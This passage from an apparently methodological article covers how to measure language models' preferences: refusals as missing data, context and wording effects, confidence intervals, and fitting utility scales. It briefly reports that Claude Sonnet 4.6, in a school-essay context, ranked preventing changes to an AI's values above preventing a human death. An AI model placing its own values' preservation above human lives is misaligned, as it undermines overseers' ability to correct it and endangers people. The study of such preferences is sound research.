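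### When the model does not choose

Sometimes a model replies that it has no preferences, comments on the question or produces unreadable text. These replies are missing data. Suppose that in 100 runs a model answers A 30 times, answers B 10 times and declines 60 times. A makes up 75% of the choices but only 30% of the runs. If the model had chosen in all 100 runs, the share of A could have been anywhere from 30% to 90%. A reader can work out this range only if the investigator reports all three counts.

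If a model declines to choose between a pair of options in all 100 runs, that pair should have no preference score. The refusals don't show which option the model prefers, even though a program that checks whether repeated replies match would give them the highest possible score for stability.

Buchanan and Foster leave invalid replies out of the choice counts and report them separately. About 3% of replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained no valid letter. Leaving these out does not distort the odds between A and B when the answer is a single token, but it can when a model reasons first, because whether it declines may depend on which option its reasoning favours. Suppose a model's reasoning favours x in half of its runs and y in the other half, but the model declines in half of the runs that favour y. It will then choose x in 67% of the runs that contain a choice,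 rather than 50%.

Resampling until the model gives a clear answer hides the same problem. At temperature 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often produced gibberish in the kidney experiment, and Dickerson and colleagues resampled until they got a decision. The models then chose the coin almost every time. This result covers only the readable replies, so it is weak evidence that higher temperatures make a model more undecided.

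### Wording and context

*Utility Engineering* tested whether superficial changes to a prompt affect the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Besides the labels, it varied the language (seven in all), capitalisation, punctuation, spacing, typing errors and the phrasing of the question. The researchers fitted a value to each outcome under each version of the prompt, and these values correlated highly between versions. They also placed the question after long records of unrelated programming work, which barely changed the values.

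Trhlik and colleagues varied the task for which the model was choosing. They presented the choice as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared the results with those from the bare question. The five models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

In one experiment, researchers asked the models to compare 15 countries on six traits, such as "better vibes" and higher life expectancy. They asked about every pair of countries in both orders, 20 times in each context. They then tested whether each model's choices differed between contexts, running 60 tests per model, one for each trait and pair of contexts. Across the five models, 37% of the tests showed a significant difference, ranging from 15 of 60 for Llama 3.1 8B to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

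For comparison, they also varied the wording and the temperature with Llama 3.3 70B. Context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests, paraphrasing in 3 of 30, and temperature in 8 of 150. At the 5% significance level, chance alone would produce positive results in about 5% of tests, which is what they found for temperature. The comparison is good evidence that context matters more than paraphrasing for this model, but it does not show how large the difference is for the other four.

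The second experiment used 50 outcomes based on *Utility Engineering*'s approach, including saved lives, sums of money and events affecting AI systems. The overall rankings were similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The researchers also calculated exchange rates, such as how much money a model treats as equal to one life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that gap is estimation error, since the highest of five noisy estimates would exceed the lowest even if context had no effect.

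These results are compatible with the high correlations in *Utility Engineering*. A correlation across a wide range of outcomes depends heavily on pairs that differ greatly, such as curing a disease and a nuclear war, whose order rarely reverses. Among 50 outcomes, the rank correlation can be 0.96 even when the typical shift is about four places, so similar outcomes can swap order while the overall ranking looks almost unchanged. When Trhlik and colleagues ranked only the outcomes about human lives, the correlation between rankings in the two least similar contexts averaged 0.71 across models and fell to 0.42 for Qwen3 30B.

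The prompt changes also differed in kind. A typing error or a record of programming work gives a model no new reason to prefer one option, but a model writing a Reddit post may have to suit its choice to the post's readers and style. Such contexts can affect answers that matter for safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

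Trhlik and colleagues do not determine whether context changes the model's own preferences or its guess about what the user wants to read. The bare question is not a neutral baseline either, because all five models ranked countries of the Global North, broadly the richer countries, higher under the bare question than on average across contexts.

Even simple rewording can change a more specific measurement, such as risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster described the same portfolios in three ways and estimated the risk aversion coefficient each time. The coefficient for Gemma 4 31B stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050, but for Llama 3.1 8B it ranged from 0.00015 to 0.0091, a factor of 60. Stability under rewording in one model therefore doesn't guarantee stability in another, so an investigator has to use some of the available calls for different wordings as well as for repeats. To predict a model's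 choices in a particular task, the investigator also needs to ask the question within that task.

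## Estimating a choice probability

The answer's token probabilities give an almost exact choice probability in one call, but only for short answers and only when the model's provider reveals them. Asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers works with any model, but the random error shrinks slowly as the number of calls grows.

### Reading the token probabilities

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) used token probabilities to study how five models choose between moral violations. Each prompt described two violations, labelled 1 and 2, and asked for the number of the worse one. The study presented 126 pairs in both orders, which required 252 readings of the token probabilities per model. Sampling 100 answers to each prompt instead would have taken 25,200 calls per model.

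An investigator has to add up the probabilities of all the token forms of each answer to get the choice probability right. Suppose a model's first token is "A" without a space 40% of the time, "A" with a space 20%, "B" without a space 30%, "B" with a space 2%, and something else 8%. The totals are 60% for A and 32% for B, so the choice probability of A is 60/92, or 65%. An investigator who overlooked the forms with a space would get 40/70, or 57%.

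Dividing by 92% is called normalising over the valid labels, and the result doesn't show how often the model would have said something else. In the moral choices, the two labels together averaged at least 98.4% of the probability in every model, so normalising changed little. The labels' total probability is still worth reporting, because it was much lower for Llama 3.1 70B in Buchanan and Foster's experiments.

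Labels should also differ in their first token. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, give the example of "move left" and "move right", which begin with the same token, so the first token's probability can't distinguish between them. For longer answers, the investigator has to multiply the probabilities of successive tokens. The same word may also be split into tokens in several valid ways, as *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (2026) notes, and the probabilities of all of them count towards the answer. In models such as GPT-2, the space after a word belongs to the next token, so *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (2025) includes the probability that the next token begins with a space. Without that step, the figure for "car" could include some of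 the probability of "carpet".

Commercial services that reveal probabilities usually list only the most likely tokens. Wasson and colleagues received probabilities for five tokens per call from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, eight from Grok 4.1 Fast and 20 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran Llama 4 themselves and could read its whole distribution. If a list of five gives "1" 97%, omits "2" and ends with a token at 0.2%, then "2" has a probability of at most 0.2%. The log-odds of "1" over "2" are therefore at least 6.2, whereas assigning "2" a probability of zero would make them infinite.

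Some services don't provide probabilities, so Wasson and colleagues left out Anthropic's Claude. They also switched off reasoning in every model they tested.

### Counting repeated answers

If a model picks A in a share p̂ of n independent answers, the standard error of that share, its typical distance from the true choice probability, is approximately

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

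If a model chooses A in 7 of 10 answers, the estimated standard error is 0.145. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 42% to 98%. This method is unreliable when the observed share is near 0% or 100%. If a model picks A in all 10 answers, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval containing only 100%, although a model with a choice probability of 90% would produce that result about a third of the time.

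The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error separately for each possible true probability. It keeps every value that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed share. A true probability of 40%, for example, has a standard error of 0.155 with ten answers, so an observed 70% is 1.94 standard errors away and 40% just stays in the interval. Solving for both limits gives

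$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with z = 1.96. Seven choices out of 10 are therefore compatible with any choice probability from about 40% to 89%, which includes a slight preference for B.

| Answers | Standard error if 70% are A | Wilson interval if 70% are A | Wilson interval if all are A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.145 | 40% to 89% | 72% to 100% |
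| 100 | 0.046 | 60% to 78% | 96% to 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 67% to 73% | 99.6% to 100% |

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several kinds of interval on simulated data with known true probabilities. Even with 100 observations, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all probabilities as equally likely both performed well at every sample size from 3 to 100. For 7 out of 10, the Bayesian interval runs from 39% to 89%, nearly the same as the Wilson interval, so the choice between the two hardly matters. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that the Wilson interval was among the best for small samples of yes-or-no data.

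These intervals assume that every answer has the same probability of being A and that no answer affects another. Answers to benchmark questions often violate the first assumption because some questions are harder than others. Repeated calls with an identical prompt satisfy both assumptions, as long as each call starts a new conversation and the provider does not change the model during sampling.

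Counting sampled answers is least informative about very strong preferences. Choice probabilities of 99% and 99.9% correspond to log-odds of 4.6 and 6.9, a large difference on a preference scale. But a model that chooses option A with 99% probability will choose it 100 times in a row 37% of the time, and a model at 99.9% will do so 90% of the time. Reading the token probabilities once would distinguish the two models.

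### Models that reason before answering

When a model reasons before it answers, its choice probability depends on all the reasoning it might have produced. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) defines the probability of an answer as a sum over every possible reasoning text, or trace, that leads to it:

$$P(A \mid x)=\sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(A \mid x,z)$$

Here x is the prompt and z is a trace. The token probabilities at the end of a trace give only the last factor, and only for that trace.

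Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning traces lead it to give A a probability of 99%, and the other 40% lead it to give B a probability of 99%. The choice probability of A is then about 60%, but a reading from one trace would suggest near certainty, as in the earlier reasoning example. Averaging the readings from many traces would estimate the choice probability correctly, but only slightly more precisely than counting the answers. With 100 traces, the standard error would be 0.048 instead of 0.049, because nearly all the variation comes from differences between traces.

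*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks the probability of each final answer throughout a reasoning trace, starting before the first word. The starting value is the choice probability, and later values depend on what the model has already written. An investigator can estimate the value at a later point by cutting the trace there and sampling many continuations.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used this method on traces in which a hint had led a model to a wrong answer. They removed the hint from the prompt and, after each sentence of the trace, sampled 100 continuations of the text up to that point. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the trace. An estimate made partway through a trace can therefore be biased towards one answer, even if the model has not yet stated a decision.

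Macar and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model, whether to interview a job candidate, and ran each prompt 100 times. On eight prompts chosen because the answers varied, the model said yes in 46% of runs on average. Because they were chosen this way, these prompts don't show how common such near-ties are. But for these applicants, you could have learned almost nothing from a single run about how the model usually decides.

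Switching off reasoning makes the token probabilities usable again, but it changes the behaviour under study. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite evidence that models can reach different conclusions when they elaborate first. If people will use a model with reasoning switched on, the investigator has to sample whole answers, including the reasoning, and count the final choices.

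### Questions, wordings and repeats

A precise estimate of the choice probability for one prompt can still be a poor estimate for other wordings of the same question. Suppose an investigator wants the average choice probability over all reasonable wordings of a question. The average is 0.5, and the probabilities for individual wordings have a standard deviation of 0.10. A single answer to a randomly chosen wording then has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.01 (0.10²) comes from differences between wordings and 0.24 from random sampling.

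With W wordings and R answers to each, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{0.01}{W}+\frac{0.24}{WR}$$

Extra repeats reduce only the second term. The table shows the effect of dividing calls in different ways.

| Wordings | Answers per wording | Total calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.050 |
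| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.100 |

For a choice probability averaged across wordings, 100 answers to one wording give about as accurate an estimate as one answer to each of 20 wordings. Even 10,000 answers to one wording give a less accurate estimate than 100 answers spread over ten wordings. An investigator studying one exact prompt, such as the fixed prompt in a company's product, can ignore variation between wordings and use every call to repeat that prompt.

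Many studies also want to generalise over questions, for example from particular choices about money to a model's general attitude to risk. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, provides a formula for this case. Without its terms for temperature and for the models that score the answers, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{Q}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W}+\frac{\sigma_{qw}^2}{QW}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{QWR}$$

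Q is the number of questions. The first two variances describe differences between questions and between wordings. The third describes how the effect of wording differs from question to question, and the fourth covers differences between repeats and any variation the other terms don't explain. An investigator can estimate all four from a small pilot study with several questions, wordings and repeats, then compare possible designs before running the main study.

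Messing analysed 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judge models rated each response as safe or unsafe. Differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance of the average safety score, while repeated calls and the wording of the judges' instructions each accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49% and took nine times as many calls. Increasing this to five wordings and eight repeats reduced it by only another 5% and took 120 times as many calls as the original design. In this analysis and a second one, on political ideology, the usual standard error was 53% to 70% smaller than one that included every source of variation.

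An interval that leaves out a source of variation becomes less reliable as the sample grows. Messing showed this with 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Three judge models scored each contest under five wordings. With 2,000 contests, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because they narrowed around the result for that one combination. Messing therefore advises readers to treat an interval based only on reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

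Wording seems to matter much more in *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which altered the questions in eight common benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The alterations included typing errors, extra spaces, quotation marks and paraphrases. *Brittlebench* divided the variance in whether a model answered correctly into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for about half the variance in most open-weight models and for more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A single type of alteration changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

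By contrast, Messing attributes only 2.7% of the variance to wording on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that Romanou and colleagues also used. Much of the gap arises because the Brittlebench figures describe variation in individual answers, including the effects of alterations that help on one question and hurt on another. Messing's figure describes the error of an average over 200 questions, where many of those effects cancel. In the earlier one-question example, wording contributes 4% of the variance of a single answer but 81% of the variance of an average based on one wording. The alterations also differed, as Messing used four ordinary instructions and excluded a fifth that failed to ask for a letter. Including it would have raised the share to 70%.

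Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the share of variation they attribute to wording can include sampling noise and is an upper limit. Sampling one answer to each of 100 wordings may give the most accurate average, but measuring how much of the variation comes from the wordings requires at least two answers to some of them.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the two sources separately. They gave 12 models ten questions from international surveys of human values, such as how important God is in the respondent's life. To measure sampling noise, they asked each question ten times in one wording with different random seeds. To measure the effect of wording, they used 30 system prompts (background instructions that precede a question) that varied in tone and in how they described the respondent. The sum of the two standard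 deviations exceeded the spread between the models' average answers in 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that had enough valid answers.

This result is a strong warning against placing a model on a map of cultural values after asking once. The models may still be distinguishable in those 49 cases, because an average over 30 wordings is much less noisy than one answer. The reported sampling noise is also too low for some commercial models. Nguyen and Ahmad recorded none for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because Anthropic's service has no seed setting and they ran the model at settings they treated as deterministic. When the wording changed, the same model gave a different answer to a question about homosexuality in 25 of 29 cases.

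The relative size of these sources also depends on the outcome measured. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers to each. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were and 4% of the variance in how many ideas a model gave. Repetition explained 11% and 34%, respectively. Percentages from another study are therefore a poor guide to how many wordings a preference study needs, and a pilot is worth running.

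An investigator who collects 100 answers to ten wordings of a question should not treat them as 100 independent observations, an error that Lin (2026) calls pseudoreplication in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. The investigator can simply calculate the share of answers that choose A for each wording and treat the ten shares as the observations. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the shares divided by the square root of ten, and it includes variation from both the wording and the random sampling of answers. With only ten observations, a 95% interval should extend about 2.26 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. If each wording appears in both option orders, the investigator should first correct for position within each wording.

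### Probabilities that a model states or acts out

Asking a model directly how likely it is to choose A would take much less computation than sampling its choice repeatedly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked models to state probabilities for a list of travel destinations, because reading logits or sampling repeatedly was infeasible at the scale of the study. This is a reasonable way to study whether the stated probabilities are reproducible. But a stated 60% is also generated text, and it need not match how often the model picks A.

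Gu and colleagues tested whether models can act according to probabilities they know. In 1,024 separate calls, they told models to choose one of four servers with equal probability. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70% of the time, server B 30%, and the other two almost never. The models could work out that equal probabilities were the best strategy but did not follow it. Changing the temperature or top-p did not solve the problem in similar tests with numbers. When a prompt supplied a random number, larger models could use it to choose with the right probabilities, which suggests that their difficulty is in producing randomness.

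In *Failure to Mix* (2025), models also failed to match requested probabilities when each probability was tested over 100 independent calls. An investigator who asks a model to answer in proportion to its preferences would therefore measure this failure along with the preferences.

Asking for many choices in a single reply does not help, because each choice can depend on the ones before it. When Gu and colleagues requested 1,024 random digits at once, the output sometimes repeated a pattern every ten digits. Each digit's overall share then looked roughly correct, even though the draws were far from independent. The first digits were still biased across separate replies.

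Stated probabilities can, however, help predict human opinion. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) prefers them to token probabilities, citing earlier evidence that they match surveys of people more closely. Token probabilities tend to concentrate on fewer answers than human opinions do. This concentration is a drawback when simulating a population, but it is part of the result when measuring what the model itself will choose. *SelfReflect* (2025) tested whether 20 models could summarise their own range of possible answers, and it also suggests using independent samples to get an accurate account of that range.

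## Fitting a utility scale to many choices

A choice probability describes one pair of options. To compare many options at once, researchers fit a utility scale, which gives each option a number and predicts each choice probability from the difference between the two options' numbers. The scale can also predict choices for pairs that researchers never showed the language model. This saves many calls, because 500 options form 124,750 pairs, and asking about each pair ten times would take more than 1.2 million calls.

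### From forced choices to utilities

*Utility Engineering* fitted such scales to 23 language models, 18 open-weight and five commercial. It used 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some were personal, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and others concerned the world, such as a fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact.

They began with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often. They presented each pair in both orders using the forced-choice prompt, usually sampled ten answers per prompt at temperature 1, and pooled the counts. They then fitted Thurstone's model, giving each outcome its own mean and variance. The mean is the outcome's utility, and the variance allows choices involving some outcomes to be noisier than choices involving others.

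The procedure uses the first fit to choose the next pairs. Among the pairs not yet asked, it picks those whose fitted means are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons. If too few pairs meet both conditions, it relaxes the conditions and, if necessary, fills the batch with random pairs. The researchers asked the language model about the new pairs, refitted the scale to all the answers, and repeated this for a set number of rounds. For the same number of questions, this method gave more accurate predictions than choosing pairs at random.

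Finally, they tested the scale on pairs held out from the fit. For each pair, they checked whether the language model had more often chosen the predicted winner, the option with a predicted probability above 50%. Accuracy is the share of pairs for which it had.

### A small fit

Suppose an investigator offers a language model three prizes, a kayak, a horse and an apartment, and collects 20 answers for each pair, ten in each order. The language model picks the horse over the kayak 14 times, and the apartment over each of the other prizes all 20 times. The Bradley–Terry model, which is close to Thurstone's and easier to calculate, puts the horse's utility above the kayak's by ln(14/6), or about 0.85.

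The apartment's lead over the horse has no best finite estimate, because a larger lead always fits the answers better. The 40 unanimous answers have a probability of 83% if the lead is 5, and above 99% if it is 10. The 95% interval starts at about 2.7 and has no upper limit. The ranking is clear, but the apartment could be three times as far from the horse as the horse is from the kayak, or thirty times.

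Adding a fourth prize that falls between the horse and the apartment solves the problem. Here that prize is a car, and the counts in the table are again invented. The fit finds the values at which each prize's expected number of wins equals its actual number. With the kayak at 0, the horse is at 0.90, the car at 2.94 and the apartment at 4.56.

| Pair | Wins out of 20 | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
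| Horse over kayak | 14 | 71% |
| Car over horse | 17 | 89% |
| Apartment over car | 16 | 84% |
| Car over kayak | 19 | 95% |
| Apartment over horse | 20 | 98% |
| Apartment over kayak | 20 | 99% |

The apartment's lead over the horse is now 3.7, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 5.0. The interval has an upper limit because of the comparisons with the car. If the investigator had instead collected those 60 answers on the apartment's two original pairs, and they had all been unanimous again, the interval would still have no upper limit.

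One answer about a pair with choice probability p provides p(1 − p) units of information about the log-odds. This is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.01 at 99%, so the lopsided pair needs about 25 times as many answers for the same precision. Adaptive selection therefore favours close pairs. But the distance from the best outcome to the worst then becomes a sum of many small steps, and it is correct only if the steps add up as the formula assumes.

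Software often hides the problem of unanimous pairs by returning a finite number. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, ranked 200 films by the choices of eight language models and added small pseudo-counts, or imaginary results, so that a film with only wins or only losses would get a finite score. With pseudo-counts, the lead in a unanimous pair depends on how many questions the investigator asked. For example, adding half a win to each side turns 20 wins out of 20 into a lead of 3.7, and 100 out of 100 into a lead of 5.3.

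The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, can also mislead here. It resamples the recorded answers at random, refits the scale to each new sample and measures how much the results vary. If all 20 answers to a question are the same, every new sample of them is identical, so the least certain distance on the scale can look the most precise.

Giving each option its own variance makes a small fit even less informative. With four prizes, the model would have six free quantities once the zero and unit of the scale are fixed, and only six pairs to fit, so a close match would be almost automatic. Using the same variance for all the prizes, as in Thurstone's Case V, leaves three free quantities, so the scale can fail to fit the six counts.

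### What the fit shows

In *Utility Engineering*, the fitted scale was more accurate for language models that scored higher on MMLU. The more capable models also chose more decisively, and circular preferences, or cycles, fell below 1% in the largest. The researchers then trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity as it processes that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

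These results are good evidence that a single ranking summarises most of a large model's choices, but weaker evidence about the distances between options. In Thurstone's model, the option with the higher mean is always the predicted winner, whatever the variances, so stretching or squeezing the scale without changing the order would not affect the accuracy. Accuracy also depends on which pairs are tested, since almost any scale will correctly predict a choice between a kayak and an asteroid impact.

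The fall in cycles partly repeats the finding about decisiveness. Suppose a model has a perfectly consistent scale and picks x over y 76% of the time, y over z 76% and x over z 91%. If the investigator samples one answer per pair, the three answers will form a cycle about 10% of the time through noise alone. A model with the same ranking but stronger preferences would show fewer cycles, so separating noise from real inconsistency takes stricter tests.

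A good fit also doesn't show what the ranking is based on. A model that always chose the outcome it expected most people to want would produce an excellent fit, and so would one that always chose the longer description.

The best evidence that the distances between utilities are meaningful comes from choices about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If they are, a lottery's utility should equal the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A ranking alone cannot determine that average. The researchers found that the gap between a lottery's utility and this average shrank as models became more capable, both when the prompt stated the probabilities and when it left them unstated, as with which party will win an election. In a separate test with open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

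The researchers also found that pooling both orders improved predictions on held-out pairs, and concluded that models pick the same letter in both orders to express indifference. For example, GPT-4o answered A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000 and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. A fixed bias toward A would produce the same pattern, because it would decide the choice whenever the two options differed in value by less than the size of the bias. If so, the model may still prefer either the car or the $3,000.

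Small errors in distance matter most when researchers convert utilities into exchange rates. For each good, such as lives saved in a particular country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of N units:

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

"Utility Engineering" models the utility of N units of a good as a ln N + b. It uses the fitted curves to calculate how many units of one good have the same utility as one unit of another, and reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate is exp(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their b values. With a at 0.5, a difference of 1.15 gives a rate of about ten to one, and a difference of 0.8 gives about five to one. Because the rate is this sensitive to b, it needs its own error range even when the curve fits well.

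### Later uses of the method

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) used the same kind of prompt and fit to study GPT-5.1's views on teaching. A panel of experts helped draw up 48 principles for AI systems in education. For each principle, Autenrieth wrote one scenario that followed it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. The 144 scenarios form 10,296 pairs, few enough to ask about all of them. Asking about each pair ten times, five in each order, took 102,960 calls.

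The fitted scale matched GPT-5.1's majority choice in 92.79% of pairs, and 99.78% of sampled triples contained no cycle. GPT-5.1 differed from the experts mainly on topics where the experts disagreed with each other, such as emotional support for learners.

The design makes high coherence fairly easy to reach. Suppose a model always preferred scenarios that follow a principle to neutral ones, and neutral ones to those that contradict a principle, and settled every other pair with a single coin toss. About 97% of its triples would contain no cycle, and a fitted scale would reproduce at least 84% of its choices. GPT-5.1 had cycles in only 0.22% of triples, compared with 2.7% for this hypothetical model, so it must also rank scenarios of the same kind. The hypothetical model is a fairer baseline than one that tosses a coin for every pair, which would produce cycles in 25% of triples. The 92.79%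 may also overstate how well the scale predicts choices if the comparison includes pairs that Autenrieth used in the fit.

Jee and Shaw's film rankings correctly predicted 69% to 83% of choices on held-out pairs, which was 82% to 90% of the best accuracy possible given how consistently each model answered. Jee and Shaw deliberately asked about many films of similar strength, whose order is hard to predict, so the lower figures do not show that models have less coherent views on films than on education.

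They also ran the models at temperature 0, so their scores summarise which films beat which others when the model gives its most likely answer, and cannot be used to calculate choice probabilities at temperature 1.

In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents to give them particular beliefs or behaviours, then used utilities to check whether the training had also done damage by weakening unrelated preferences. Their work builds on Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal note on the need for better model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so they can study it.

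They collected choices among 500 items, fitted Thurstonian utilities and calculated a decisiveness score:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\left|2P(x \succ y)-1\right|\,\right]$$

P is the fitted choice probability, and the average runs over pairs of items. The score is 0 if every pair splits evenly, 0.5 if every pair splits 75 to 25, and 1 if every choice is certain.

Nutter and colleagues compared two ways of training. In direct training, they trained the finished chat model on the documents. In grafting, they trained an earlier version, from before the model learned to act as an assistant, and added the resulting changes to the finished model. The table gives the scores multiplied by 100.

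| Model | Before training | After direct training | After grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

For Qwen3-14B, direct training had the same effect on the score as moving every pair from an 83–17 split to a 67–33 split. Grafting did less damage in all three models. The DeepSeek result is less certain because it comes from one trained behaviour and one training run, whereas the other two rows average over four behaviours.

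A fall in the decisiveness score can have several causes, and the score does not distinguish between them. A model scores near zero if it chooses at random, or if it always picks the first option and the investigator pools answers from both orders. A model with strong but circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) can also score zero, because a scale that fits all three preferences equally well must give the three options the same utility. Decisiveness also rises as the sampling temperature falls, so scores are comparable only between models sampled at the same temperature.

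### Estimating a formula for utility

A list of fitted utilities gives no value for an option outside the list. When options differ in measurable attributes, a formula based on those attributes can replace the separate utilities, and it may need only one or two coefficients. Buchanan and Foster used this approach to estimate financial risk aversion in language models.

They built 170 portfolios by combining 17 expected returns, from 2% to 18%, with ten standard deviations, from 10% to 55%. They assumed that a portfolio's value is

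$$V = \mu - \beta R, \qquad R = \sigma^2 + \mu^2$$

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and R is the average squared return. A positive β means that the model avoids risk, and a β of zero means that it looks only at the expected return.

Suppose a safer portfolio has a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%, and a riskier one has a return of 13% and a standard deviation of 35%. The riskier portfolio returns 7 percentage points more, and its R is higher by 1,133. A model with a β of 7/1,133, or about 0.0062, is indifferent between the two, and a model with a lower β prefers the riskier one.

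For the estimates, Buchanan and Foster left out pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, since every model should make the same choice between them. An algorithm then selected pairs from the rest that had large differences in return and in R. It also kept the two differences as unrelated as possible, because nobody could separate their effects if they always rose together.

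For the seven open-weight models, they used 680 pairs in both orders and calculated the position-corrected gap in log-odds, Δz, directly from the logits. They then fitted the equation

$$\Delta z = \kappa\,\Delta\mu - \kappa\beta\,\Delta R$$

by least squares. The coefficient on return is κ, and dividing the coefficient on R by it and reversing the sign gives β.

The five commercial models required sampled answers. Buchanan and Foster used 400 pairs in both orders and asked each version 20 times, or 16,000 requests per model. They assumed that the log-odds of choosing A were

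$$\alpha + \gamma_1\Delta\mu + \gamma_2\Delta R$$

where α is the average position bonus, and found the coefficients that made the observed counts most likely. In this case β is −γ₂/γ₁.

Near-unanimous pairs provide little information here too, so Buchanan and Foster describe a more efficient design. A broad first round gives a rough estimate of β, and a second round concentrates on pairs where the model is nearly indifferent. In their own study, they gave every pair the same number of repeats so that all the models would face the same questions.

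| Model | Risk aversion, β | Scale at temperature 1, κ |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.098 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.039 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.249 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.381 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.284 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.162 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 1.482 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.004 | 0.393 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.488 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.044 |
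| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.632 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.311 |

All twelve models avoid risk, but to different degrees. In the example above, the first four models in the table would prefer the safer portfolio, and the other eight would prefer the riskier one. Predicting a model's choices requires both columns. Gemma 4 would pick the riskier portfolio about 95% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B would pick the safer one only 53% of the time, despite its much higher β.

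### Why the ratio survives a change of temperature

Sampling at temperature T divides every logit gap by T, so the coefficients that an investigator estimates from sampled choices are

$$\gamma_1 = \frac{\kappa}{T}, \qquad \gamma_2 = -\frac{\kappa\beta}{T}$$

The temperature divides both coefficients, so it cancels from their ratio. For Gemma 4, the coefficients at temperature 1 are 1.48 and −0.0066. At temperature 2 they would be 0.74 and −0.0033, but β would be 0.0045 at both temperatures. The model's point of indifference between return and risk therefore stays the same, and an investigator who doesn't know the temperature can still estimate β, but not κ. The cancellation is exact only for one-token choices without top-p truncation.

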